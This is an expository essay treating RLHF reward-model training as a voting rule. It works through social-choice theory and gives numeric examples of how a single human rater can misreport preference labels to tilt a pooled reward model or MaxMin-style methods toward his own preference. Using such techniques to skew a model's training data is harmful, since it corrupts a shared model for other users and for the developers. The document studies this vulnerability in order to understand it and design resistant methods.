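# Kelly-strategyproof set-valued voting rules and the gaming of pooled preference labels in reward modelling

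## Pooled preference labels and the vocabulary of voting

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a candidate response and returns a number, which is higher for responses that people are likely to prefer. Developers of language models train it on preference labels, which human raters produce by marking the better of two responses to the same prompt. The developers then adjust the language model until its responses score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a language model. Preference data serve as a proxy, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

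Raters disagree, so training a reward model also means deciding whose judgment prevails. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision, and elections are its standard example. It has a large literature on strategic voting, in which a voter gets a better result by misstating his preferences on the ballot. A rater who cares how the model turns out is in much the same position. Social choice theorists have worked out when a method of counting gives such a person no reason to lie, mostly with committees and electorates in mind.

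### From labels to a trained model

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the standard recipe. Developers fine-tune a model already trained to predict text on a small set of good demonstrations, then sample responses from it and have raters compare them. When raters rank more than two responses, developers often split the ranking into pairwise comparisons. They then pool all the comparisons.

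To get from the pool to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model assumes that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}},$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that $y$ wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only differences matter: adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes none of the probabilities.

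Training consists of choosing the scores that make the observed labels most likely. Each label, with $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the other, contributes a penalty of

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\big),$$

and the developers minimise the sum. Suppose the pool held nothing but labels on one pair, two thirds of them in favour of $y$. The best-fitting lead for $y$ would then be the logarithm of the odds, $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

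That sum does not depend on who gave each label. Two votes for $y$ and one for $y'$ produce the same lead whether they come from three people with firm and opposite opinions or from one person who wavered. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying assumption that raters are interchangeable and their conflicting labels are noisy readings of one truth. This is reasonable for tasks on which people largely agree, but not where they hold different values. The single score also reflects much besides quality. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists honesty, tone and length among its ingredients, as well as the rater's culture and the interface used for the comparison.

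In the last step the developers train the language model itself, which in this context has the name "policy" and the symbol $\pi$. They look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, $\pi_{\text{base}}$; KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Without the penalty the policy tends to drift toward odd responses that the reward model overrates. If training reached the exact optimum, the result would be

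$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours responses with higher scores. It matters a good deal to a rater thinking of misreporting his labels because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, small shifts in the scores can have large effects on the model. If $y$ has the lead of 0.69 from above and the starting model produced $y$ and $y'$ equally often, the trained policy produces $y$ twice as often as $y'$ with $\beta = 1$ and 32 times as often with $\beta = 5$. In the second case, a two-to-one split among the raters gives $y$ 97% of the two responses' combined output.

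Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the labels, most often with direct preference optimization. In Rawat's view, the pooling problem remains, because the method replaces explicit scores with implicit ones and still does not address whose preferences count.

### Training as an election

In voting terms, the raters are the voters, and the candidate responses to a prompt are the alternatives on the ballot. The labels for that prompt stand in for a profile, which is a list of rankings, one per rater. Training is the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns a profile into an outcome. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) draws a similar correspondence for several kinds of machine-learning system, from auctions to alignment.

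Whoever picks the loss function therefore also picks a voting rule, usually without meaning to. Under idealised conditions, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. If developers instead take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores, the fit ranks responses by the number of pairwise contests they win. The position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues for openly treating such choices, and the prior choice of who should supply the feedback, as questions of social choice.

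Voting theory does not fit preference labelling perfectly, because a voter ranks a short list of candidates, while a rater sees only a few pairs from an unlimited number of possible responses. The reward model also has to extrapolate to prompts that nobody labelled. The definitions below ignore these differences and assume a fixed prompt, a finite list of responses and a full ranking from every rater.

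### The definitions on one small profile

Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue. Response $a$ is a correct two-sentence answer, $b$ is a page of well-organised physics, and $c$ is the same physics in a muddled order. Three raters rank them as follows, where $\succ$ means "better than" and $\sim$ means "exactly as good as".

| Rater | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1, who likes brevity and then order | $a \succ b \succ c$ |
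| 2, who wants the physics | $b \succ c \succ a$ |
| 3, who stops reading after two sentences | $a \succ b \sim c$ |

**Strict and weak preferences.** Raters 1 and 2 have strict preferences, meaning that their rankings contain no ties. Rater 3 has a weak preference, which is a ranking that may contain ties. Every strict preference is also a weak one, so a theorem about weak preferences concerns a larger set of profiles than a theorem about strict ones.

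**Single-valued and set-valued rules.** A single-valued, or resolute, rule always returns exactly one response. "Return rater 1's favourite" is single-valued, and on this profile it returns $a$. A set-valued rule returns a non-empty set of responses, called its choice set, which may contain one response on some profiles and several on others. "Return every response that is some rater's favourite" is set-valued, and its choice set on this profile is $\{a,b\}$.

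**Pareto-optimality.** One response Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good for every rater and better for at least one. Here $b$ dominates $c$, because raters 1 and 2 prefer $b$ and rater 3 does not prefer $c$. Nothing dominates $a$ or $b$, since each is some rater's sole favourite. A rule is Pareto-optimal if it never returns a dominated response, which on this profile means that it never returns $c$.

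The **majority margin** of one response over another is the number of raters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. Raters who see a tie count for neither. Here $a$ beats $b$ by two raters to one, a margin of 1, and beats $c$ by the same margin. Response $b$ beats $c$ by two to zero, a margin of 2. Halpern and colleagues state margins as shares of the population, which would make these one third, one third and two thirds.

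The **Condorcet winner**, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, is the response that beats every other response in pairwise majority comparison. In this profile it is $a$, but some profiles have no Condorcet winner. If rater 3 changes his mind and reports $c \succ a \succ b$, a majority prefers $a$ to $b$, a majority prefers $b$ to $c$, and a majority prefers $c$ to $a$. These majority preferences form a cycle even though each rater's own ranking is consistent.

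A rule is **anonymous** if it treats raters alike, so that the outcome stays the same when raters exchange rankings. "Return rater 1's favourite" is not anonymous, because if rater 1's favourite is $a$ and rater 2's is $b$, the outcome changes from $a$ to $b$ when they swap rankings. Pooling labels without names makes anonymity more or less automatic, at least when all raters label the same pairs. A rule is **neutral** if it treats responses alike, so that renaming the responses renames the outcome in the same way. A rule that breaks ties alphabetically is not neutral.

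These two fairness conditions already prevent a rule from always choosing a single winner, as the circular profile shows. Suppose we rename $a$ as $b$, $b$ as $c$, and $c$ as $a$. Rater 1's ranking becomes rater 2's, rater 2's becomes rater 3's, and rater 3's becomes rater 1's. The collection of rankings is unchanged, so an anonymous rule must return the same set as before, while a neutral rule must return the renamed set. A rule that is both must therefore return $\{a,b,c\}$, the only non-empty set that the renaming leaves unchanged.

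Brandt (2010), in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, makes the same point with two people who each favour a different one of two alternatives. He objects to a rule that must pick a single winner from the rankings alone when nothing in them separates the candidates. He does not object to having a single winner, which is often a practical necessity. A coin toss could choose one fairly, but it would add information that is not in the rankings.

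### Gaming, carelessness, disagreement and sabotage

Gaming here means giving a false label in order to move the trained model toward one's own preference. Rater 1 likes the two-sentence answer best and the page of orderly physics second. If he thinks the orderly physics is the only serious rival to his favourite, he might mark the muddled version as better than the orderly one, even though he believes the opposite. His aim would be to lower the score of $b$ so that the model learns to answer briefly.

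A developer who finds the label "$c$ over $b$" in the dataset cannot tell that this is what happened. Rater 1 may have clicked on the wrong side, or the label may come from someone who prefers the muddled version or who wants the model to give bad answers. The row is identical in all these cases, but they need very different remedies.

Careless errors with no consistent direction tend to average out as labels accumulate, and the Bradley-Terry model accounts for them by treating every choice as partly random. Honest disagreement is not an error. A rater who labels according to strong political views is not gaming anything as long as his labels match his own ranking. The developer may still decide that such raters make up too much of the pool, but that is a question about which raters to choose.

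Sabotage is harder to separate from gaming, since in both cases someone means to change the model. Researchers who study sabotage usually assume that an adversary controls some fraction of the data and can flip labels at will, and they look for training methods that tolerate the damage. They don't need to model what the adversary wants. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) distinguish their approach from this work in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that each rater has his own reward function and tries to maximise the final policy's average reward under it. Because a rater lies only when doing so raises that average, the developer can look for a strategyproof training procedure, under which honest labelling serves each rater at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do. Strategyproofness does not protect against a saboteur, because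 someone who wants the worst response to win can honestly report it as his favourite.

In that model, the payoff depends on the trained policy and not on the reward model's scores, which seems right, since people use the policy and never see the scores. A rater lies by labelling throughout as though they had different preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues rule out flipping individual labels after the fact, because they did not want to count it as manipulation when a rater corrects a label that came out wrong by chance.

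All of this assumes that a rater cares about the model and has some idea of how his labels affect it. A contractor paid per label may neither care nor know, and then he has no motive to game the labels. A motive is easier to imagine in a member of the public invited by a company to help shape its model, or in a campaigner who becomes a rater to influence it.

### What is to be decided

For a given prompt and a finite list of responses, is there an anonymous, neutral and Pareto-optimal rule under which no rater can get an outcome he prefers by reporting a false ranking, whatever his true ranking and whatever the others report? If so, does this protection still hold once the developers have trained a policy on the outcome?

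Many of the positive results in the voting literature hold only when every ranking is strict. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021), in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, see little justification for assuming this. They give the example of a voter who cares strongly about the environment and finds all parties that deny climate change equally unacceptable, and add that asking anyone for a complete strict ranking of 20 alternatives is a heavy burden. Ties seem at least as natural among a language model's responses. Samples for one prompt tend to cluster around a few answers in slightly different words, and a rater may have no view on which wording is better. If the interface offers only two buttons, the rater has to choose one anyway. If it allows ties, the usual convention is to credit each response with half a win.

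The other is what the developers do with the choice set. Rater 1 prefers $\{a\}$ to $\{b\}$, but whether he prefers $\{b\}$ to $\{a,c\}$ depends on whether he expects to end up with $a$ or $c$, and so on how the developers turn the set into a single response or score. The economist Jerry Kelly's 1977 test counts a false report as profitable only if the liar gains however the developers convert the set, which suits a rater who knows nothing about the tie-break. But the formula for the policy requires a number for every response, and the choice set doesn't include these numbers. Someone has to write the conversion into the training code, and a rater who learns it can plan his reports around it.

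## How one rater can tilt a pooled reward model

The Bradley-Terry fit turns raters' rankings into numbers, and a rater who knows how can work out by hand when a false label would benefit them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the fit ranks responses by their Borda count when developers collect equally many labels on every pair. Social choice theorists have long known that voters can gain by misreporting under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have the same incentive.

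### Why the fit counts wins

Under the Borda count, a response earns one point from a rater for every response that the rater ranks below it, and its score is the sum over all raters. If every rater labels every pair once, in line with a strict ranking, a response's Borda score equals the number of labels it wins.

To see why the fit follows the same count, fix a prompt, write $r(a)$ for the score of response $a$, and write $p(a,c)$ for the share of the labels on $a$ and $c$ that favour $a$. At the best-fitting scores, no small change to any one score reduces the total penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(a)$ to zero gives

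$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c).$$

The right-hand side is the number of labels that $a$ won, divided by the number of raters. The left-hand side is the number of wins that the scores predict for $a$, also divided by the number of raters. So the fitted scores make every response's predicted wins equal its actual wins.

Suppose $a$ has a higher score than $b$. The scores then give $a$ better odds than $b$ against every third response, and better than even odds against $b$ itself, so $a$ has more predicted wins than $b$. Because predicted and actual wins agree, $a$ also won more labels. By the same reasoning, equal scores mean equal wins. Ranking by score is therefore the same as ranking by Borda count.

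Only the order carries over. The theorem does not fix the gaps between the scores, and the trained policy depends on those gaps.

### Two false labels out of eighteen

Suppose three raters each label all six pairs of four responses, which makes 18 labels. Raters 1 and 2 rank the responses $a \succ b \succ c \succ d$, and rater 3 ranks them $b \succ a \succ c \succ d$. Rater 3 wants $b$ to win, so they report $b \succ c \succ d \succ a$ instead.

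| Response | Labels won, all honest | Labels won, rater 3 lying |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 8 | 6 |
| $b$ | 7 | 7 |
| $c$ | 3 | 4 |
| $d$ | 0 | 1 |

The lie puts $b$ in first place. Rater 3 changes only two labels, those comparing $a$ with $c$ and $a$ with $d$, so $a$ loses two labels and $b$ gains none. His label comparing $a$ with $b$, the only two responses with a chance of winning, remains truthful.

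He can do this because the Borda count gives more weight to a rater's preference between two responses the further apart he ranks them. Raters 1 and 2 put $b$ directly below $a$, so each adds one point to $a$'s lead. Rater 3 takes three points off that lead by moving $a$ to the bottom. With $m$ responses, one liar could take off $m-1$ points, enough to outweigh $m-2$ raters who place $b$ directly below $a$, or 18 such raters when there are 20 responses.

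In the honest data, $a$ and $b$ win every label against $c$ and $d$, so widening the gap between the two pairs always improves the fit, and no finite scores are best. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle such cases by adding a small penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r(a)^2$, which keeps the scores finite, and the theorem still holds. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, $a$'s lead over $b$ approaches $\ln 2$, or 0.69, while $c$ and $d$ keep falling further behind. Rater 3's false labels give $c$ and $d$ a win each over $a$, so the fit no longer needs a penalty. It puts $b$ about 0.44 above $a$, with $c$ 0.84 below $a$ and $d$ 2.32 below. The score gap between $a$ and $b$ therefore differs between the two datasets, even though the leader is one label ahead in both.

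Suppose the starting model produces the four responses equally often and training reaches the exact optimum. If the penalty in the honest case is vanishingly small, the policy's output is as follows.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ and $d$ together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, $\beta = 1$ | 67% | 33% | almost 0 |
| Rater 3 lying, $\beta = 1$ | 32% | 50% | 17% |
| Honest, $\beta = 5$ | 97% | 3% | almost 0 |
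| Rater 3 lying, $\beta = 5$ | 10% | 90% | under 0.2% |

With $\beta = 1$ it isn't obvious that the lie helps rater 3. He gets more of his favourite, but about one response in six is now one he likes less than $a$, and if he finds $c$ or $d$ bad enough he will regret lying. With $\beta = 5$ this drawback almost disappears, so training harder on the reward model makes this particular lie both more effective and safer.

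Rater 3 also needs to know roughly what the others think. If raters 1 and 2 had ranked the responses $a \succ c \succ b \succ d$, the same false report would have left $a$ and $c$ tied for first on 6 points, with $b$ on 5. He would have helped $c$, which he likes less than $a$, and gained nothing. Still, one profile on which the lie helps him is enough to show that the fit is not strategyproof.

In the finished dataset, $a$ is still the Condorcet winner, beating each alternative by two labels to one, but the fit ranks it second. A developer who noticed this mismatch could not conclude that a rater had lied, because honest raters can produce it too. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a population in which 60% prefer $a$ to $b$, 60% prefer $a$ to $c$, and 90% prefer $b$ to $c$. Nobody lies in this example, yet $a$ beats both alternatives by majority and the fit puts $b$ first.

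A rater can have a good motive for such a lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The fitted reward model therefore gives that information a lower score, even though it matters enormously to a minority and barely inconveniences the rest. A pairwise label records which response a rater prefers, but not how strongly. A low-income applicant who understood the method could make up for that by ranking the rival response last, below answers he thinks are worse.

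### Where the match with Borda breaks down

The theorem assumes that developers draw pairs uniformly at random, that they have unlimited labels, and that the reward model can give each response any score. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice.

If some pairs receive more labels than others, predicted and actual wins still agree, but a response's win total now depends on how often the developers paired it with each opponent. If each rater in the dataset with rater 3's lie labels the pair $a$ and $b$ three times and every other pair once, $a$ wins 10 labels and $b$ wins 9, so the fit puts $a$ first. The reported rankings are unchanged, so their Borda counts still favour $b$. With two labels per rater on that pair, the fit gives $a$ and $b$ equal scores. Developers might naturally collect extra labels on the closest contests, and here that would have reduced the effect of the lie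 without their intending it.

When there are few labels, the fitted reward model reflects the wins in the sample, which can differ from those in the population of raters, and some pairs will have more labels than others even under a uniform random draw.

A reward model cannot freely choose a score for each response because it computes scores from features that responses share. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a small example with three responses described by two yes-or-no features. A reward model that uses only the first feature must give the first and third responses equal scores, however the raters label them. If those two responses have different Borda counts, the fitted model cannot reproduce the Borda ranking. Because responses share features, a false label about one can also change the score of another that resembles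 it, an effect the theorem does not account for.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the prediction in a simulation closer to ordinary training, using a continuum of alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility for an alternative was its number. Above 0.8, half the population valued it at twice its number and the other half at zero. The alternatives above 0.8 therefore had the highest average utility but middling Borda counts, because half the population ranked them last. The learned scores closely tracked the Borda count rather than the average utility. The Borda count is thus a fair guide to how a pooled reward model will respond to a label, though the exact arithmetic of the four-response example may not carry over to a real model.

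### Learning each rater's rewards separately

Some methods for diverse preferences estimate a separate reward function for each rater or group, then look for a policy that serves everyone. The trick with $c$ and $d$ does not apply to these methods directly because they don't use the Borda count, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a closely related trick does.

In their model there are $k$ raters, and the developers can describe every response by a list of numerical features. Each rater's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its features, with weights that only he knows. The developers give each rater a fixed set of pairs, and he labels them according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities given by his true weights or, if he lies, by false ones. With enough labels the developers can recover the weights he used, so the examples treat those weights as his report.

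The first method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, selects the policy with the highest total reward over all raters, using cautious estimates of the rewards. Suppose responses have two features, brevity and warmth. Rater 1 cares only about brevity and has weights $(1, 0)$, while rater 2 cares only about warmth and has weights $(0, 1)$. Response $a$ has features $(\frac12, \frac12)$ and response $b$ has features $(\frac34, 0)$. Honest reports give $a$ a total of 1 and $b$ a total of $\frac34$, so the method trains the model to produce $a$, and rater 1 gets $\frac12$. If he instead reports $(1, -1)$, as though he disliked warmth, his apparent reward from $a$ drops to zero. The apparent total for $a$ falls to $\frac12$, below $b$'s $\frac34$, so the method switches to $b$ and rater 1 gets $\frac34$.

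MaxMin-RLHF instead maximises the reward of the worst-off rater, but it is vulnerable to the same false report. Suppose rater 2's weights are now $(\frac12, \frac12)$. If both raters report honestly, $a$ gives each of them $\frac12$, while $b$ gives rater 1 $\frac34$ and rater 2 $\frac38$, so the method picks $a$. If rater 1 pretends to detest warmth, he appears to get nothing from $a$, while the worst-off rater under $b$ still appears to get $\frac38$, so the method picks $b$. Rater 1's true reward rises from $\frac12$ to $\frac34$ because the method protects whoever appears worst off, which gives raters a reason to appear worse off than they are.

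Kleine Buening and colleagues construct an example in which one such rater ruins the policy for everyone else and gains almost nothing himself. Suppose there are eleven raters, and the features are accuracy, wit and the number of bullet points. Ten raters care only about accuracy, and each gives it a weight of 0.1. Rater 1 cares only about wit and gives it a weight of 1, so nobody cares about bullet points. Response $a$ scores almost 1 on accuracy and zero on the other features. Response $b$ scores zero on accuracy and 0.01 on wit, and its bullet-point score is also almost 1 but slightly higher than $a$'s accuracy score.

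With honest reports, $a$ has a total reward of almost 1 and $b$ has 0.01, so Pessimistic Social Welfare chooses $a$. Rater 1 then reports that he cares only about bullet points, with a weight of 1. This makes $b$'s total appear slightly higher than $a$'s, so the method chooses $b$. The true total falls from almost 1 to 0.01, all of which goes to rater 1. The proof allows the wit score to be arbitrarily small, so the loss can be arbitrarily close to the entire original total. Even unlimited data would not help, because the construction already assumes perfect estimates of the reported weights.

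Bullet points play the same role here as $c$ and $d$ in the Borda example. Nobody is contesting them, and the liar uses them to exaggerate a preference that he could not express as strongly by telling the truth. The construction also depends on the ten honest raters having weak preferences. Each has a tenth of the weight that the model allows, so one person reporting at full strength can match all ten together. If each of them also had a weight of 1, response $a$ would have a total of almost 10 and the lie would fail. The result is therefore a worst case, and it does not show how often anything like it would happen among real raters.

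Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median-based method that resists this kind of exaggeration under further assumptions. They also prove that any fully strategyproof method can do $k$ times worse than the best policy.

### Evidence that people misreport to steer a model

These results show that raters can gain by lying, but there is little evidence on whether they do. The most relevant experiments deal with a music recommender and a bargaining game, not with people comparing a language model's responses.

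Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) recruited 750 people online for the music study in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* and analysed data from 657 of them. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions on the researchers' own player. The player chose songs at random, so participants' behaviour did not affect which songs came next. The researchers varied only what people believed. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information.

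Participants who were told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told about listening time. Those who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not. People evidently adjust their feedback to what they think an algorithm does with it, but they are not necessarily lying, since a person who presses "like" more often may well like all of those songs. If the behaviour were purely strategic, the instructions about likes should have had the most effect on people who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no strong sign of this, which they call surprising.

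The better evidence of false labels comes from their survey. They asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it, then had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% as clear descriptions of acting now to shape later recommendations, 28% as describing no such behaviour, and the rest as unclear. The 47% figure is rough, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Some answers describe giving false labels. One participant hated a Blink-182 song that came up during the study but gave it a thumbs-up in the hope of hearing similar bands. A rater does the same thing when he marks a poor response as the better one because it has a trait he wants more of.

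A listener who does this improves his own feed, whereas a rater's labels are pooled to train a model that everyone shares. The participants most like raters were those who believed they were helping to map the general population's taste, and they gave less feedback than the others.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) comes closer to the case of a shared model. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The participants responded to 24 proposals for dividing $10. The researchers told 110 of them that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and did not tell the other 103 this. The first group rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $3 or less ($p = 0.01$), and treated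 fair offers no differently. In a second experiment, people who believed that only others would ever meet the AI behaved in the same way.

So some people will change the training data to change a model, even when they gain nothing themselves. Turning down $3 cost them at most 15 cents, though, because participants received only 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round. The people training the AI also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, which the control group did not, and feeling watched may explain part of the difference. They also pushed the AI toward fairness, which many developers would welcome.

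The effect seems robust. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports it across five studies, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from their university, WashU. The participants may have been following a social norm about setting a good example rather than calculating anything, a possibility that *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) examines in three more experiments. As an example from outside the laboratory, Treiman and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter conversations in 2016. Users deliberately taught it racist and sexist language, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Their effort was concerted, but it looks more like sabotage than like raters pursuing a model they would want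 to use.

Opinions that raters make up on the spot could hide strategic labels in an existing preference dataset, as could careless clicks and honest disagreement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no settled opinion before they are asked. Removing the most inconsistent raters from their data flipped the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A tilted model also doesn't prove that any rater lied. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) show in *Feedback Gerrymandering* that whoever decides which rater judges which item can steer the scores with honest labels alone.

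## Why no single-winner rule can rule out gaming

Pooled Bradley-Terry training, Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF all give some rater a reason to lie. The philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that every reasonable voting system is likewise open to strategic voting. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved this for systems that don't use chance, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. Both proofs apply to procedures that always choose one winner.

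### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose a fixed number of raters rank a finite list of responses. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, any strategyproof single-valued rule that accepts every profile of strict rankings and has at least three possible winners is a dictatorship.

A possible winner is a response that the rule returns on at least one profile. In a dictatorship, one particular rater's favourite among the possible winners wins on every profile. Such a rule is strategyproof because the dictator already gets that favourite and nobody else's labels have any effect. An anonymous rule cannot have a dictator, so every anonymous single-valued rule with at least three possible winners can be gamed.

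With only two possible winners, majority vote is strategyproof, because a rater can change the result only by voting for the response he likes less. May's theorem of 1952, which Grossi (2021) sets out in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, shows that for two responses and an odd number of raters, majority vote is also the only single-valued rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic, where "monotonic" means that a winner never loses because a rater moves it up. The original list of responses can be longer. A developer who discards 18 of 20 responses before reading any labels, then takes a majority vote on the other two, has a strategyproof rule, though he may have discarded the best response.

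The requirement to accept every profile matters because each extra ranking could give a rater who holds it a reason to lie, and could also be submitted as a false report by a rater who doesn't. A rule that is strategyproof for all rankings stays strategyproof if raters can only hold some of them, but the reverse does not follow.

Strategyproofness is a demanding condition because it excludes profitable lies even on profiles that a rater would never recognise. Grossi concedes that assuming a manipulator knows everyone else's ballot is generally unrealistic, but defends the assumption as a worst case because nobody can tell in advance how much a manipulator will know. The theorem guarantees that a profitable lie exists on some profile, but not that such profiles are common, that the gain is large or that the rater could work out what to report.

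Changing the labelling interface does not prevent gaming. Gibbard derived the result from a more general theorem about any procedure in which participants' actions together determine an outcome, whether those actions are rankings, star ratings or written critiques. Unless the procedure has a dictator or fewer than three possible outcomes, some participant will, with certain preferences, have no action that is best regardless of what the others do. That participant has to guess how the others will act, which strategyproofness is meant to make unnecessary.

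### From strategyproofness to dictatorship

The easiest proof to follow uses a condition called Maskin-monotonicity, after the economist Eric Maskin. It requires that a winning response $x$ still wins after some raters change their rankings, as long as nobody moves a response from below $x$ to above it.

The Borda count violates this condition in the earlier example with four responses. When rater 3 falsely reports $b \succ c \succ d \succ a$, $b$ wins. If he switches to his honest ranking, $b \succ a \succ c \succ d$, no response overtakes $b$, because $b$ is first in both rankings, yet $a$ wins. The violation and the profitable lie involve the same two profiles. Grossi recounts that the French Academy of Sciences tried the Borda count and gave it up because it was so easy to manipulate, and that Borda, a member, replied that he had intended it only for honest men.

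Muller and Satterthwaite proved in 1977 that a single-valued rule on the full set of strict rankings is strategyproof exactly when it is Maskin-monotonic. To see that strategyproofness implies monotonicity, suppose one rater changes his ranking from $R$ to $R'$ without moving any alternative from below $x$ to above it, but the winner changes from $x$ to $y$. If $R$ places $y$ above $x$, a rater who truly holds $R$ gains by reporting $R'$. If $R$ places $y$ below $x$, so does $R'$, and a rater who truly holds $R'$ gains by reporting $R$. Both cases violate strategyproofness. If several raters change their rankings, the same argument applies to each change in turn.

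The proof of the other direction uses a trick that also appears in *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023). Suppose $x$ wins when a rater reports his honest ranking $R$, $y$ wins when he reports a false ranking $R'$, and he prefers $y$ to $x$. Let $R^*$ be $R$ with $y$ moved to the top. Since $y$ was already above $x$ in $R$, nothing new overtakes $x$ when the rater switches from $R$ to $R^*$, so a monotonic rule must still return $x$. Nothing overtakes $y$ when he switches from $R'$ to $R^*$, because $y$ is first in $R^*$, so the rule must also return $y$. A single-winner rule cannot return both, so no profitable lie exists.

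It remains to show that monotonicity leaves only dictatorships. Two raters and three responses are enough to show how the argument works.

If both raters rank $x$ first, $x$ must win, because $x$ wins on some profile and keeps winning when both raters move it to the top and reorder the other responses in any way. So $y$ never wins when both raters prefer $x$ to $y$. If it did, both raters could move $x$ to the top without moving any response from below $y$ to above it. Then $y$ would still win, but $x$ must win because both raters rank it first.

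Let rater 1 report $x \succ y \succ z$ and rater 2 report $y \succ x \succ z$. Both prefer $x$ to $z$, so the winner is $x$ or $y$. Suppose it is $x$, and let rater 2 move $x$ to the bottom, reporting $y \succ z \succ x$. Response $z$ still cannot win, because both raters prefer $y$ to it. Response $y$ cannot win either. If it did, it would also win when rater 2 returned to the previous report, since rater 2 ranks $y$ first in both reports, but $x$ wins on that profile. So $x$ wins with rater 1 ranking it first and rater 2 ranking it last. By monotonicity, $x$ then wins on every profile where rater 1 ranks it first, because no response that was below $x$ in either ranking moves above it. We then say that rater 1 controls $x$. If $y$ had won on the original profile instead, the same steps with the raters exchanged would show that rater 2 controls $y$.

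Therefore, for any two responses $x$ and $y$, either rater 1 controls $x$ or rater 2 controls $y$. In particular, either rater 1 controls $a$ or rater 2 controls $b$. If rater 1 controls $a$, then rater 2 controls neither $b$ nor $c$, since otherwise the rule would have to return two winners when rater 1 ranked $a$ first and rater 2 ranked the response he controlled first. Taking $x = b$ and $y = c$ then shows that rater 1 controls $b$, and taking $x = c$ and $y = b$ shows that he controls $c$. Rater 1 therefore controls all three responses, which makes him a dictator. If rater 2 controls $b$ instead, the same reasoning shows that he is the dictator.

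Longer proofs cover any number of raters and responses. *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) uses one argument to prove both this result and Arrow's earlier impossibility theorem about combining rankings into one collective ranking.

### The objection to single winners

Several economists thought the theorem proved less than it seemed to. Brandt quotes Peter Gärdenfors, who in 1976 called single-valuedness "rather restrictive and unnatural", and Kelly, who a year later called it "unreasonable". Salvador Barberà made similar criticisms.

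Their case rests on ties like the circular profile described earlier, where an anonymous and neutral rule must return all three responses. Two raters who disagree over two responses also create a tie, because swapping their rankings has the same effect as swapping the responses' names. A single-valued rule must then favour a rater or a response, even though nobody has misreported.

The objection is sound, but ties alone do not explain the theorem. With seven raters and three responses, this conflict never arises. Renaming the responses can leave a collection of strict rankings unchanged only if the number of raters is divisible by two (when the renaming swaps two responses) or by three (when it cycles all three). Seven is divisible by neither, so anonymous and neutral single-valued rules exist. The theorem still applies to them, so each can be gamed on some profile. Dropping the single-winner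 requirement repairs the unfairness in tied cases and also changes what counts as a successful lie. Any protection against gaming would have to come from that second effect.

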